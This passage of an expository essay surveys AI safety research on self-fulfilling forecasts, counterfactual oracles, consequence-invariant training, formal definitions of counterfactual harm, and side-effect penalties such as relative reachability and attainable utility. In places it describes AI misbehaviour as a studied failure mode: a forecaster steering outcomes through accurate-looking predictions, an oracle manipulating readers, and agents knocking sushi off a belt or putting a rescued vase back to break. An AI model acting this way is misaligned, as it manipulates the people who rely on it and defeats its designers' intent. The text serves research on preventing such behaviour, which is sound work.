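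The bank run violates this condition, because moving the forecast from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the risk by 0.8. Retraining still settles, but where it settles depends on the starting forecast. Any start above 0.5 leads to 0.9, and every later failure then seems to confirm the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that search for stable models converge to the one with the greatest error after deployment.

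With the rescue, retraining alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 indefinitely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes similar oscillation and a related danger in hospitals. If a model flags patients who are likely to be readmitted, and the extra care they receive works, retraining on their good outcomes can make the model underestimate the risk for later patients who may not get that care.

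### Choosing a forecast by an explicit rule

When several forecasts would each come true if issued, even an AI that only predicts is in effect free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to issue, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues give this choice to the ordinary code around the predictor. That code must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. As one criterion, they suggest preferring the consistent forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. In the bank run example, this criterion selects a forecast of 0.1, which is accurate and harmless. The choice still depends on how the designers defined harm and on the predictor's estimates of it.

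The rule can choose only among consistent forecasts. Suppose depositors are more nervous and flee whenever the published risk exceeds 0.05. Publishing 0.1 would then start a run, so the only consistent forecast is 0.9. The forecaster can avoid the run only by deliberately understating the risk or by publishing nothing. Comparing the outcomes of releasing and withholding the forecast would reveal this danger, but checking the forecast for consistency would not.

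If no forecast is consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing the one that comes closest. In the rescue example this is 0.5, which misses the resulting 0.9 risk of failure by 0.4. Publishing 0.51 would miss by 0.41, but it would prompt the rescue and cut the risk to 0.1. Choosing 0.5 therefore makes the forecast one percentage point more consistent but the risk of failure 80 points higher, so a sensible rule would have to weigh consistency against safety.

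### Reporting a set of forecasts

Heitzig proposes removing a forecaster's freedom to choose among answers instead of regulating it. People consult a forecaster because they want its answers to influence them, so this influence is not a defect. The concern is that a capable system might choose answers that bring about outcomes it prefers. Heitzig's forecaster therefore reports a set of probabilities, C, selected by a fixed mathematical rule.

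Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the forecaster reports C. It is not enough to require that f(C) belong to C, since {0.1} and {0.9} both pass that test in the bank run and the choice between them returns. Heitzig requires more:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Readers of a reported set of probabilities may narrow it to some part C′ and act on that. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result. Many sets may meet this condition, but there is always a smallest one, and Heitzig proposes reporting it.

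The calculation starts from the empty set, which represents giving no answer. In the rescue example, suppose the authorities act if the highest number in the report exceeds 0.5. With no answer, the bank fails with probability 0.9, so 0.9 enters the set. Reporting 0.9 would bring a rescue, which lowers the probability of failure to 0.1, so 0.1 enters as well. No subset of {0.1, 0.9} leads to a further value, so the calculation stops there and gives that set as a consistent answer, although no single number would be consistent.

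The same method gives different reports for the bank run depending on what silence does, again assuming that people react to the highest number:

| Situation | Risk if there is no answer | Smallest consistent set | Risk after reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run, silence is reassuring | 0.1 | {0.1} | 0.1 |
| Bank run, silence is alarming | 0.9 | {0.9} | 0.9 |
| Rescue | 0.9 | {0.1, 0.9} | 0.1 |

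In the second row, depositors expect a forecast and withdraw their money when none appears. The rule then gives 0.9, although 0.1 would also have been accurate and would have prevented the run. The forecaster exercises no discretion, but the bank probably still fails.

Heitzig acknowledges that the smallest set may omit some consistent forecasts, and gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each prove correct. If she gets no answer, the chance is 0.4, and repeated forecasting from there drifts down to 0.1. The smallest set therefore contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. A variant that must include every consistent forecast reports the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. In the bank run example where silence reassures depositors, that variant reports {0.1, 0.9}, and depositors who react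 to the highest number withdraw their money.

For smoother reactions, the smallest interval runs from the probability when no answer is given to the consistent forecast that repeated forecasting would reach from there. Heitzig proves this for reactions that rise continuously with the forecast, provided that a range of values never provokes a more extreme reaction than the values within it. The proof does not cover the sudden run at 0.5, because that reaction is not continuous.

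### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

A different approach is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) design a question-answering AI, called a counterfactual oracle, whose only incentive is to answer this question. They are concerned that an AI could manipulate its users through its answers.

Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance of an "erasure", E. If an erasure happens, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value F and scores the answer o against it. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Its reward is

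R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain from influencing readers. Its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. In the bank run, with reassuring silence, that answer is 0.1. Because erasures are random, conditioning on one gives the same result as intervening to cause one, as with the noisy switch.

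Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, a published prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8, while a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error on erased answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not, since even with a perfect oracle of this type, each profitable company would earn 30 per cent more than its forecast.

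An erasure must also leave people without an answer from any oracle. If people who lose an answer ask a second oracle, the first should predict what happens after they read the second one's answer, and that answer may be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures occur only in the model the AI uses for planning, so users never lose an answer.

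Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask the system for the probability of an event on the assumption that its output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. A second copy of the system can then act as a guardrail on whether to show people the answer. If the assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer would count as correct.

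Heitzig objects that the assumption is false as soon as someone reads the answer. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Supervisors deciding whether to rescue a bank need to know what will happen if they do nothing, and the unread forecast of 0.9 gives them that information. The rescue then makes the forecast false, as they intended. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about predictions of future risks, the best of which are those that people prevent from coming true.

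The unread forecast is less useful to a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will survive now that everyone has seen the number. If depositors withdraw their money whenever the forecast is above 0.05, the oracle still outputs 0.1, and the bank then fails with probability 0.9. The 0.1 would have been correct if the forecast had not been published.

The gap widens as people come to depend on a forecaster. If supervisors use its reports to decide which banks to inspect, supervision will be poor in a year when nobody reads them, and that year's bank failure rate will be a poor guide to the rate in an ordinary year. Erasing only one answer keeps the imagined world closer to the real one, but people may learn the same thing from the forecaster's other answers, and then the erasure no longer removes the forecaster's influence. Even when the unread forecast is correct, it provides only one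 of the two probabilities needed to calculate an impact.

### Training that does not favour particular outcomes

Bengio and colleagues also try to ensure that training never gives a predictor an incentive to influence outcomes. They ban rewarding it for the consequences of its released answers. This also rules out choosing between versions of a model by their accuracy after deployment, since that would favour versions whose forecasts make the world easier to predict.

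They state the idea formally as a symmetry called consequence-invariance. Let σ be a rearrangement of the possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. For example, σ might reverse the result of every future coin toss. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

so swapping equivalent futures in the question leaves the answer unchanged. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q), meaning that it gives no better score for favouring one of two equivalent futures. The exact Bayesian posterior has this symmetry, but so does a useless predictor that always answers 0.5. Bengio and colleagues require it of the training process and not of each trained predictor, because an imperfect predictor will almost certainly make some lopsided errors.

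Their main example is a random walk. A marker on the number line repeatedly moves one step left or right, and its probability of moving right equals the published forecast of that move, kept between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is therefore self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the marker towards position 10 by publishing 3/4 when the marker is left of 10 and 1/4 when it is right of 10. All its forecasts would be accurate, so no test of accuracy would reveal the steering.

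The symmetry here is a mirror that swaps left and right, reversing the random noise and the released forecasts as well. It preserves the prior probabilities if all possible released forecasts are equally likely beforehand, which Bengio and colleagues assume. Let b(z) be the forecast of a step to the right from position z, minus 1/2. Consequence-invariance then requires

b(−z) = −b(z)

To guide the marker to 10 from every starting point, the predictor must push right at both 5 and −5, so b(5) and b(−5) must both be positive. The equation makes one the negative of the other, so no consequence-invariant predictor can do this.

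Bengio and colleagues state two limits. First, the equation does not stop a predictor from pushing the marker towards a target that the mirror leaves in place, such as 0, because pushing towards 0 from both sides satisfies it. Second, by the same reasoning, a predictor may push outwards from 0 in both directions. If harm occurs when the marker reaches either 10 or −10, consequence-invariance does not prevent the predictor from making that harm more likely.

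The protection also depends on how many symmetries map the outcome to a distinct alternative that the predictor's questions can express. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They give a favourable case in which the marker moves around a circle and a random shift after deployment makes every position equally likely, so the predictor cannot favour any position. By contrast, a bank's failure and its survival have different effects on depositors, borrowers and other banks, and past data reveal many of those differences, so probably no rearrangement swaps the two and preserves all the other probabilities. If so, consequence-invariance does not determine whether to publish 0.1 or 0.9.

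## What would have happened in the particular case

In the running example, a warning lowers the failure rate among weak banks from 60 to 50 per cent, an interventional impact of −0.1. Warnings could produce these rates by saving 10 banks in every 100 and making no difference to the rest, or by saving 50 and causing 40 others to fail. The case-level counterfactuals differ, because a bank that failed after a warning would have failed anyway in the first situation but would probably have survived without the warning in the second.

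### Calculating a counterfactual

A structural causal model answers such questions in three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened in this case.
2. Change the action by replacing its equation.
3. Recompute the outcome from the new action and the inferred noise.

In the bank example, a bank fails if its random number U₃ is below the failure probability in the table. Suppose a weak bank received no warning and failed. Would a warning have saved it?

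Weak banks without a warning fail when U₃ is below 0.6. This bank failed, so its U₃ was between 0 and 0.6, with every value equally likely. Setting A to 1 lowers the threshold to 0.5 and leaves U₃ unchanged. The bank would still have failed if its U₃ was below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 5/6. The probability that a warning would have saved this bank is therefore 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

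The interventional answer gives a higher chance of survival, because half of all weak banks survive when someone makes the forecaster warn about them. But four fifths of those survivors would also have survived without a warning. This bank failed without a warning, so it was not among that four fifths.

If the evaluator did not know whether the bank was weak, they would have to infer that too in the first step. Of the 480 banks that failed without a warning, 120 were weak and 360 were sound. Under these equations, warnings would have saved 20 of the weak banks and 72 of the sound ones, or 19 per cent of the 480.

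*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applies the same steps to robot arms. A robot pushes a red block, which hits a blue one. The model infers the blocks' mass and friction from their motion, replaces the push with a grasp, and predicts where the same blocks would have ended up.

### Why experiments cannot settle it

Let U be a fair coin that lands 0 or 1, and consider two models of how an AI's action A affects an outcome Y. In one, Y = U. In the other, Y = A xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of A and U is 1.

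| | Y = U, A=0 | Y = U, A=1 | Y = A xor U, A=0 | Y = A xor U, A=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin lands 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin lands 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability that Y=1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The interventional impact is zero both when Y = U and when Y = A xor U. In the first model the AI never changes the outcome, while in the second it changes every case, bringing about the outcome in half of them and preventing it in the rest.

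A randomised trial, however large, would find the outcome in half of each group whichever model is true. Each case goes into only one group, so the trial shows how often the outcome follows each action but not which cases would have had a different outcome under the other action. Trying both actions on the same case would distinguish the models only if the coin stayed the same between tries, and nobody can return a failed bank to its earlier condition. An experimenter who could see the coin could also distinguish them, but U, the coin, stands for whatever nobody has measured.

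Yang and colleagues state the same limit for robots. Recorded data determine the average effect of switching from one action to another, but not the effect in a single situation or the probability that the switch does harm. They fill this gap by assuming that the same mass, friction and contact noise would have applied whichever action the robot took.

The bank equations contain an assumption of this kind. They compare the same U₃ with both thresholds, and the threshold with a warning is always lower, so a warning can never cause a bank to fail. Suppose instead that one random number determines whether a bank fails without a warning and an independent one determines whether it fails with a warning. Every failure rate stays the same, but a weak bank that failed after a warning would now have had a 40 per cent chance of surviving without it, whereas the original equations give zero.

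### The bounds that remain

Experiments still limit how many cases an action can have changed. Let p₁ be the failure rate when someone imposes a warning and p₀ the rate when someone prevents it. A warning destroys a bank if the bank fails with the warning and would have survived without it. The proportion of such banks satisfies

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ proportion destroyed ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The upper limit holds because every bank destroyed by a warning would fail with a warning and survive without one, so the share destroyed can't exceed the share that would fail with a warning or the share that would survive without one. The lower limit holds because, if warnings raise the failure rate, they must destroy at least enough banks to account for the rise.

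For weak banks, p₁ is 0.5 and p₀ is 0.6, so warnings cause between 0 and 40 per cent of them to fail. Since half of the weak banks fail after a warning, the probability that the warning caused a given failure is between 0 and 80 per cent (0.4/0.5).

Measuring more about each case can narrow the range. For all banks together, the failure rates of 13.2 and 16 per cent are consistent with warnings causing up to 13.2 per cent of banks to fail. Calculated separately, the limit is 40 per cent for weak banks and 4 per cent for sound ones. Averaging these, weighted by the number of banks in each group, lowers the overall limit to 11.2 per cent.

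### Two treatments with the same death rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a medical example to argue that these hidden differences matter. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments have an 80 per cent recovery rate, but according to the paper, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived.

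Their causal model gives each patient three independent traits. Half of patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment. Treatment 1 does not work on 40 per cent, and 20 per cent have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. On treatment 1, a patient dies only if they are not robust and the treatment does not work on them. On treatment 2, a patient dies only if they are allergic. For 1,000 patients, this gives:

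| | Deaths | Deaths of patients who would have lived untreated | Patients saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| Treatment 2 | 200 | 100 | 400 |

The 100 patients whom treatment 2 kills needlessly are both robust and allergic, and their share of all patients is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

To define harm in general, Richens and colleagues compare how well off a person is with how well off they would have been under a default action ā, here no treatment. Let u be the person's utility, x the circumstances that the action cannot affect, and Y_ā the outcome that would have followed from the default. The harm done by action a, given that outcome y followed, is

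h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, u(ā, x, y*) − u(a, x, y)}

The probability comes from the three-step calculation. Taking the maximum with zero means that harm includes only alternatives in which the person would have been better off. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, a patient who dies on treatment 2 suffers an expected harm of 0.5, because an allergic patient has an even chance of being robust. Averaged over all patients, the expected harm is 0.1 for treatment 2 and zero for treatment 1.

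The figure of 0.1 depends on allergy and robustness being independent. Treatment 2 would harm nobody if only patients who were going to die anyway had the allergy, and the harm would be 0.2 if only robust patients had it. No trial of treatment 2 against no treatment could distinguish these possibilities, so doctors who prefer treatment 1 must rely on knowledge of how the treatments work.

### Agents that penalise harm

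Richens and colleagues propose giving an AI the objective

V = u − λh

where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. Their example is an assistant that manages an investment of $80 for Alice, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that is certain to add $10 to whatever Alice would have earned.

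An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, at any penalty size. It either enlarges the investment or cancels it, because its objective does not distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade if the weight on harm, λ, is above about 12. With a smaller λ, it still multiplies the investment by 20, accepting an expected harm of about $158 for an expected gain of $1,900.

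Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, as ordinary rewards and expected utility do. An action is strictly harmful if another action would do less expected harm without lowering expected utility. They also prove that for every factual objective there is some change in the environment after which maximising the objective can lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains in the new environment. The theorem requires only that people's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes and that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default.

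The proof uses the same idea as the coin models. Given two treatments, A and B, with equal expected utility, one can construct two environments where A does more harm than B in one and less in the other, although each treatment's outcome probabilities are the same in both. A factual objective therefore gives each treatment the same score in both environments, so it fails to favour the less harmful treatment in at least one.

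The theorem shows that a dangerous change exists, not that it is likely. The advantage it shows for counterfactual objectives also depends on Richens and colleagues' assumption that the agent knows the true causal model. With that knowledge, the agent that maximises V avoids strictly harmful actions in both environments. But the environments produce identical data, so an agent that learned only from actions and outcomes could not calculate the right penalty. It would need other knowledge of the mechanism, or would have to use an upper limit on the harm.

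Their dose-setting experiment is a calculation using a statistical model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to randomised trial data. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms, and the default dose is zero. The best dose on average is 19.3 mg, and with λ at 100 it falls to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose would cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the average improvement by only 2 per cent.

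The published parameters imply an expected harm of only about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, against an expected improvement of about 10.4 points. This is why λ has to be so large to change the dose noticeably. The calculation also assumes that a patient's unexplained variation would have been the same without the drug. Trials can't confirm this, because no patient is observed both with and without the drug under identical conditions.

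### Requiring an actual cause

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start instead from the idea that harming someone means causing a bad outcome for them, so they need to define when one event causes another in a particular case. The simplest definition is the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Beckers and colleagues use a broader test, under which an action is an actual cause if changing it would have changed the outcome while some of the other variables, possibly none, were held at their actual values.

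An action then harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- the outcome is worse for the person than a default utility d, which represents what they could reasonably expect;
- the action, rather than some alternative, was an actual cause of this outcome rather than a better one.

The definition applies to a case where all the noise is known, and it gives a yes or no answer instead of an amount. A separate paper by the same researchers extends it to quantities.

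The second condition allows comparison with any available alternative, which changes the result for the two treatments. Suppose a patient can have either treatment or neither, and d is the utility of surviving. In the model above, 160 of the 200 patients who die on treatment 1 would have lived on treatment 2, so treatment 1 harmed them. Of the 200 who die on treatment 2, 160 would have lived on treatment 1, including all those who would have lived untreated. Under this definition, each treatment therefore harms 160 patients, which does not match the doctors' preference. Richens and colleagues object that people normally compare a medicine with no treatment when they call it harmful, not with the best possible treatment for each patient.

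### Preemption

In cases of preemption, one cause produces an outcome just before another would have produced it. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that decides to bomb what turns out to be a refugee camp, killing everyone there. Nearby rebels were about to attack the camp and would have killed all the refugees. Most people would say the drone harmed the refugees, but by the but-for test it did not, since they would have died anyway.

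Let B=1 mean that the drone bombs the camp, R=1 that the rebels kill the refugees, and D=1 that the refugees die. The equations are:

- R ← 1 if B=0, otherwise 0
- D ← 1 if B=1 or R=1, otherwise 0

Without the bombing (B = 0), the rebels would have killed the refugees (R = 1), so D would still be 1. But the rebels did not kill anyone. If B is set to 0 while R is held at its actual value of 0, the refugees live. The bombing is therefore an actual cause of their deaths, and it harmed them if d is the utility of being alive.

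The basic definition of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm here, but they also define a version that counts only effects along chosen causal paths. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Under this version, Alice harmed Bob, because the effect of her theft on Eve is ignored. The calculation is the same as holding R at 0.

Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths lets a modeller tailor the answer. Richens and colleagues accept that the answer depends on this choice and argue that it must depend on it. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. Now suppose Alice shoots Bob dead to stop Eve from torturing him to death. The equations for the two stories are identical, yet many people would say Alice harmed Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting. No formula that uses only the equations and utilities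 can give both answers.

Holding variables fixed can also imply harm where there seems to be none. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have shot the soldier instead. The soldier would have died either way, but if one holds fixed the fact that the other sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved him. The officer's inaction therefore counts as an actual cause of the death and as harm. The same step gave the right answer for the drone, so the broader test of causation needs a further principle for when the step is legitimate.

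Beckers and colleagues distinguish some cases by adding the notion of strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have led to something worse. They apply it to an autonomous car that finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him more severely. If the model contains only these two options, and Bob could expect to arrive unhurt, the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob argues that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, adding this third option to the model makes the harm strict. Bob and the manufacturer therefore disagree about which options the car had, and the definition does not settle that question.

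### Failing to help

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so simply comparing the two outcomes implies that Batman harmed him. Both accounts avoid this conclusion by using a default. Richens and colleagues treat keeping the clubs as the default action, so Batman's action matches the default and the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to Robin's utility without the clubs, so his outcome does not fall below it.

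Both also let the default depend on people's obligations. A shop assistant who refuses to hand over clubs that Bob has already paid for does harm him. Beckers and colleagues compare a waiter in the United States, who can expect a tip, with one in a European country where tips are unusual. In the case of the weak bank that failed without a warning, the forecaster's silence did no harm if silence is the default, but if the forecaster had a duty to warn, the expected harm was 1/6 of the loss.

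A default utility can still attribute harm to the wrong person when two people's actions affect a third. Richens and colleagues suppose that Alice keeps her golf club instead of giving it to Bob, and Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding the club. To count Eve's robbery as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming Bob, since giving him the club would have prevented the robbery. If each person is instead assigned a default action, Eve harms Bob and Alice only fails to help him.

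The default action has a corresponding weakness. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient, who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor's action is the same as the default, so the harm is calculated as zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is a point of comparison, not a judgement about what is right, and that the medicine should be compared here with no treatment.

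### Inferring harm from an AI's behaviour

An AI that chooses between treatments may have its own beliefs about how many patients it harms. Bellot and colleagues ask how much an observer can learn about these beliefs from the AI's decisions and their results. They treat the AI as if it acted on an internal causal model, and they assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the environment where the AI is observed. They show that an observer can put bounds on how much harm the AI believes it causes, but generally cannot determine the exact amount.

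The limits in their printed theorem appear to be wrong. They apply to the probability that both actions would succeed, not to the probability that the default would succeed where the chosen action fails. If both actions always succeed, the printed lower limit on harm is 1, although nobody is harmed. The definition of harm that Bellot and colleagues use leads instead to the limits given above for the banks. With q₁ as the success rate of the chosen action and q₀ as that of the default, these are

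max(0, q₀ − q₁) ≤ believed harm ≤ min(q₀, 1 − q₁)

For either of the two treatments, q₁ is 0.8 and q₀ is 0.5, so the believed harm is between 0 and 0.2. An AI that prescribes treatment 2 may believe that all the patients it kills would have died anyway, or that all of them would otherwise have lived. In the coin models, the believed harm is between 0 and 0.5. An AI that acts on Y = U believes that it harms nobody, while one that acts on Y = A xor U believes that it causes harm in half of all cases, even though both make the same correct predictions about each action.

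Behaviour can sometimes reveal more about an AI's beliefs. If an action succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the default would succeed 90 per cent of the time, an AI with accurate predictions must believe that the action harms at least 60 per cent of people. Bellot and colleagues find it harder to infer whether an AI believes its decisions are fair. They call a decision fair if a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, and they prove that an AI's behaviour is always compatible with the belief that its decisions are fair in this sense.

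### Blame, compensation and decisions in advance

Questions of blame and compensation concern a case that has already happened. Richens and colleagues note that a claim of negligence requires proof that significant harm occurred. Civil courts commonly ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. For a weak bank that failed after a warning, experiments can show only that the probability that the warning caused the failure is between 0 and 80 per cent. A court would therefore also need evidence about the mechanism, such as records of whether depositors withdrew their money after reading the warning.

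A large average effect can make such evidence unnecessary. Suppose banks of a certain kind failed 60 per cent of the time with a warning and 10 per cent without one. Of every 100 banks that received a warning, 60 would fail, and at most 10 of those would have failed anyway. The warning would therefore have caused at least 50 of the 60 failures, or 83 per cent, whatever the underlying equations were.

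Someone who decides beforehand has no outcome from which to infer the noise, but often does not need one. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. The gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2). Anyone who gives equal weight to a death caused and a death prevented can ignore the split between benefit and harm and compare the results of interventions. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose does this.

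Before the outcome is known, the split matters only to someone who gives harm extra weight. A patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer treatment 1, since the chance of survival is 80 per cent with either treatment. A doctor who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one has a reason to prefer it, but needs a causal model to know that it is less likely to kill. Yang and colleagues give harm extra weight in their robot's planner, which rejects a new plan if it would too often turn out worse than the current plan in the same physical situation.

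## Which alternative the AI is compared with

Suppose the bank forecaster warns about a weak bank, which then has a 50 per cent chance of failing. In the running example, weak banks fail 60 per cent of the time without a warning. Suppose also that inspectors visited weak banks before the forecaster existed, and half of those banks failed. Finally, suppose a rival forecaster would lower the failure rate to 45 per cent.

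| Alternative | Probability of failure | Difference the warning makes |
|---|---|---|
| The bank stays as it was, open for business | 0 | +0.50 |
| The forecaster publishes nothing about this bank | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Inspectors do the work, as they used to | 0.50 | 0 |
| A rival forecaster does the work | 0.45 | +0.05 |

All four differences are correct. "The difference the AI makes" has no definite value until someone specifies the alternative, or baseline. A perfect causal model would give the failure rate in every row, but it would not determine which row to use.

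For some decisions the choice of row does not matter. If an agent must choose between actions a and b, it subtracts the same baseline from both, and the baseline cancels:

[P(Y | do(a)) − P(baseline)] − [P(Y | do(b)) − P(baseline)] = P(Y | do(a)) − P(Y | do(b))

The baseline affects the choice when a rule treats increases and decreases differently, counts the size of a change in either direction, or applies a threshold. Rules meant to limit an AI's side effects usually do at least one of these.

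### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. At each step t, the agent receives its task reward r minus a penalty:

r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here s_t is the state of the world, a_t the agent's action, s′ the baseline state, d the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and β the weight of the penalty. An agent with a suitable β will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it, but will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

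- *The starting state*, s_0, is the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Never acting*, s_t^(0), is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- *Doing nothing at this step*, s_t^(t−1), is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken all its earlier actions and then done nothing instead of its latest one.

"Doing nothing" is a special action, the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

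Comparing an AI's effects with the starting state can give it a reason to prevent changes that would have happened without it, a fault called interference. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. Agents penalized for distance from the starting state removed the sushi under two of the three distance measures that Krakovna and colleagues tried. The original state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi, so the penalty gave these agents a reason to prevent the meal. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone. Similarly, an AI compared with the economy on the day of its launch would have a reason to prevent mergers and retirements.

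Comparing outcomes with a world where the agent never acts avoids interference, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. This comparison fails a second test, in which a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the world where the agent never acts, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore takes the vase off to earn the points, then puts it back on the belt to break.

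Suppose an agent loses one point for each step of deviation from the baseline. In an episode of 20 steps, an agent that rescues the vase at step 2 and leaves it safe loses about 18 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks four steps later, it loses about 4. Undoing the rescue to reduce the penalty is called offsetting. A medical AI compared with a world without treatment would likewise incur a penalty for every day that a cured patient went on living. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposed on-off comparison is a version of the same baseline.

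Some offsetting is useful. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and ought to close it again. They consider offsetting more dangerous after a long delay, because people may have made decisions that rely on the change the AI reverses.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes the agent's incentive to offset its earlier effects. The agent is penalized once, when it moves the vase off the belt, and from then on the baseline includes the intact vase. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing breaks at that step. By the time the vase breaks, doing nothing would not save it, so the baseline also contains a broken vase. The remedy is to simulate further into the future from both the action and doing nothing, with the agent inactive after that step in each case, and compare the results.

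### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Each baseline also needs a distance measure d. Krakovna and colleagues start from how easily an agent in state x could reach state y:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ, which is at most 1, discounts slow routes. If γ is 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

One possible distance is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But this equals 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare another hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

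d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(0, R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s))

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose that γ is 1 and the agent could reach all of 100 states from the baseline. An action that cuts off 40 of them has a distance of 0.4, and one that cuts off 5 has a distance of 0.05. In a test with a box blocking the way, this measure led agents to take a longer route and push the box aside, because the short route pushed it into a corner for good. Agents with the simpler measure pushed it into the corner whichever baseline they used.

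Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the agent's ability to achieve goals rather than to reach states. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best to achieve that goal. With ∅ for the no-op, the definitions are:

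Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose two auxiliary goals would be worth 10 and 20 if the agent did nothing, and 8 and 25 if it took some action. The penalty is 2 + 5 = 7, and the scale is 10 + 20 = 30. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for the action reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 7/30, or about 0.16 points.

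The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that as few as five were enough. They argue that this works because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others, including the correct goal that the designers failed to specify.

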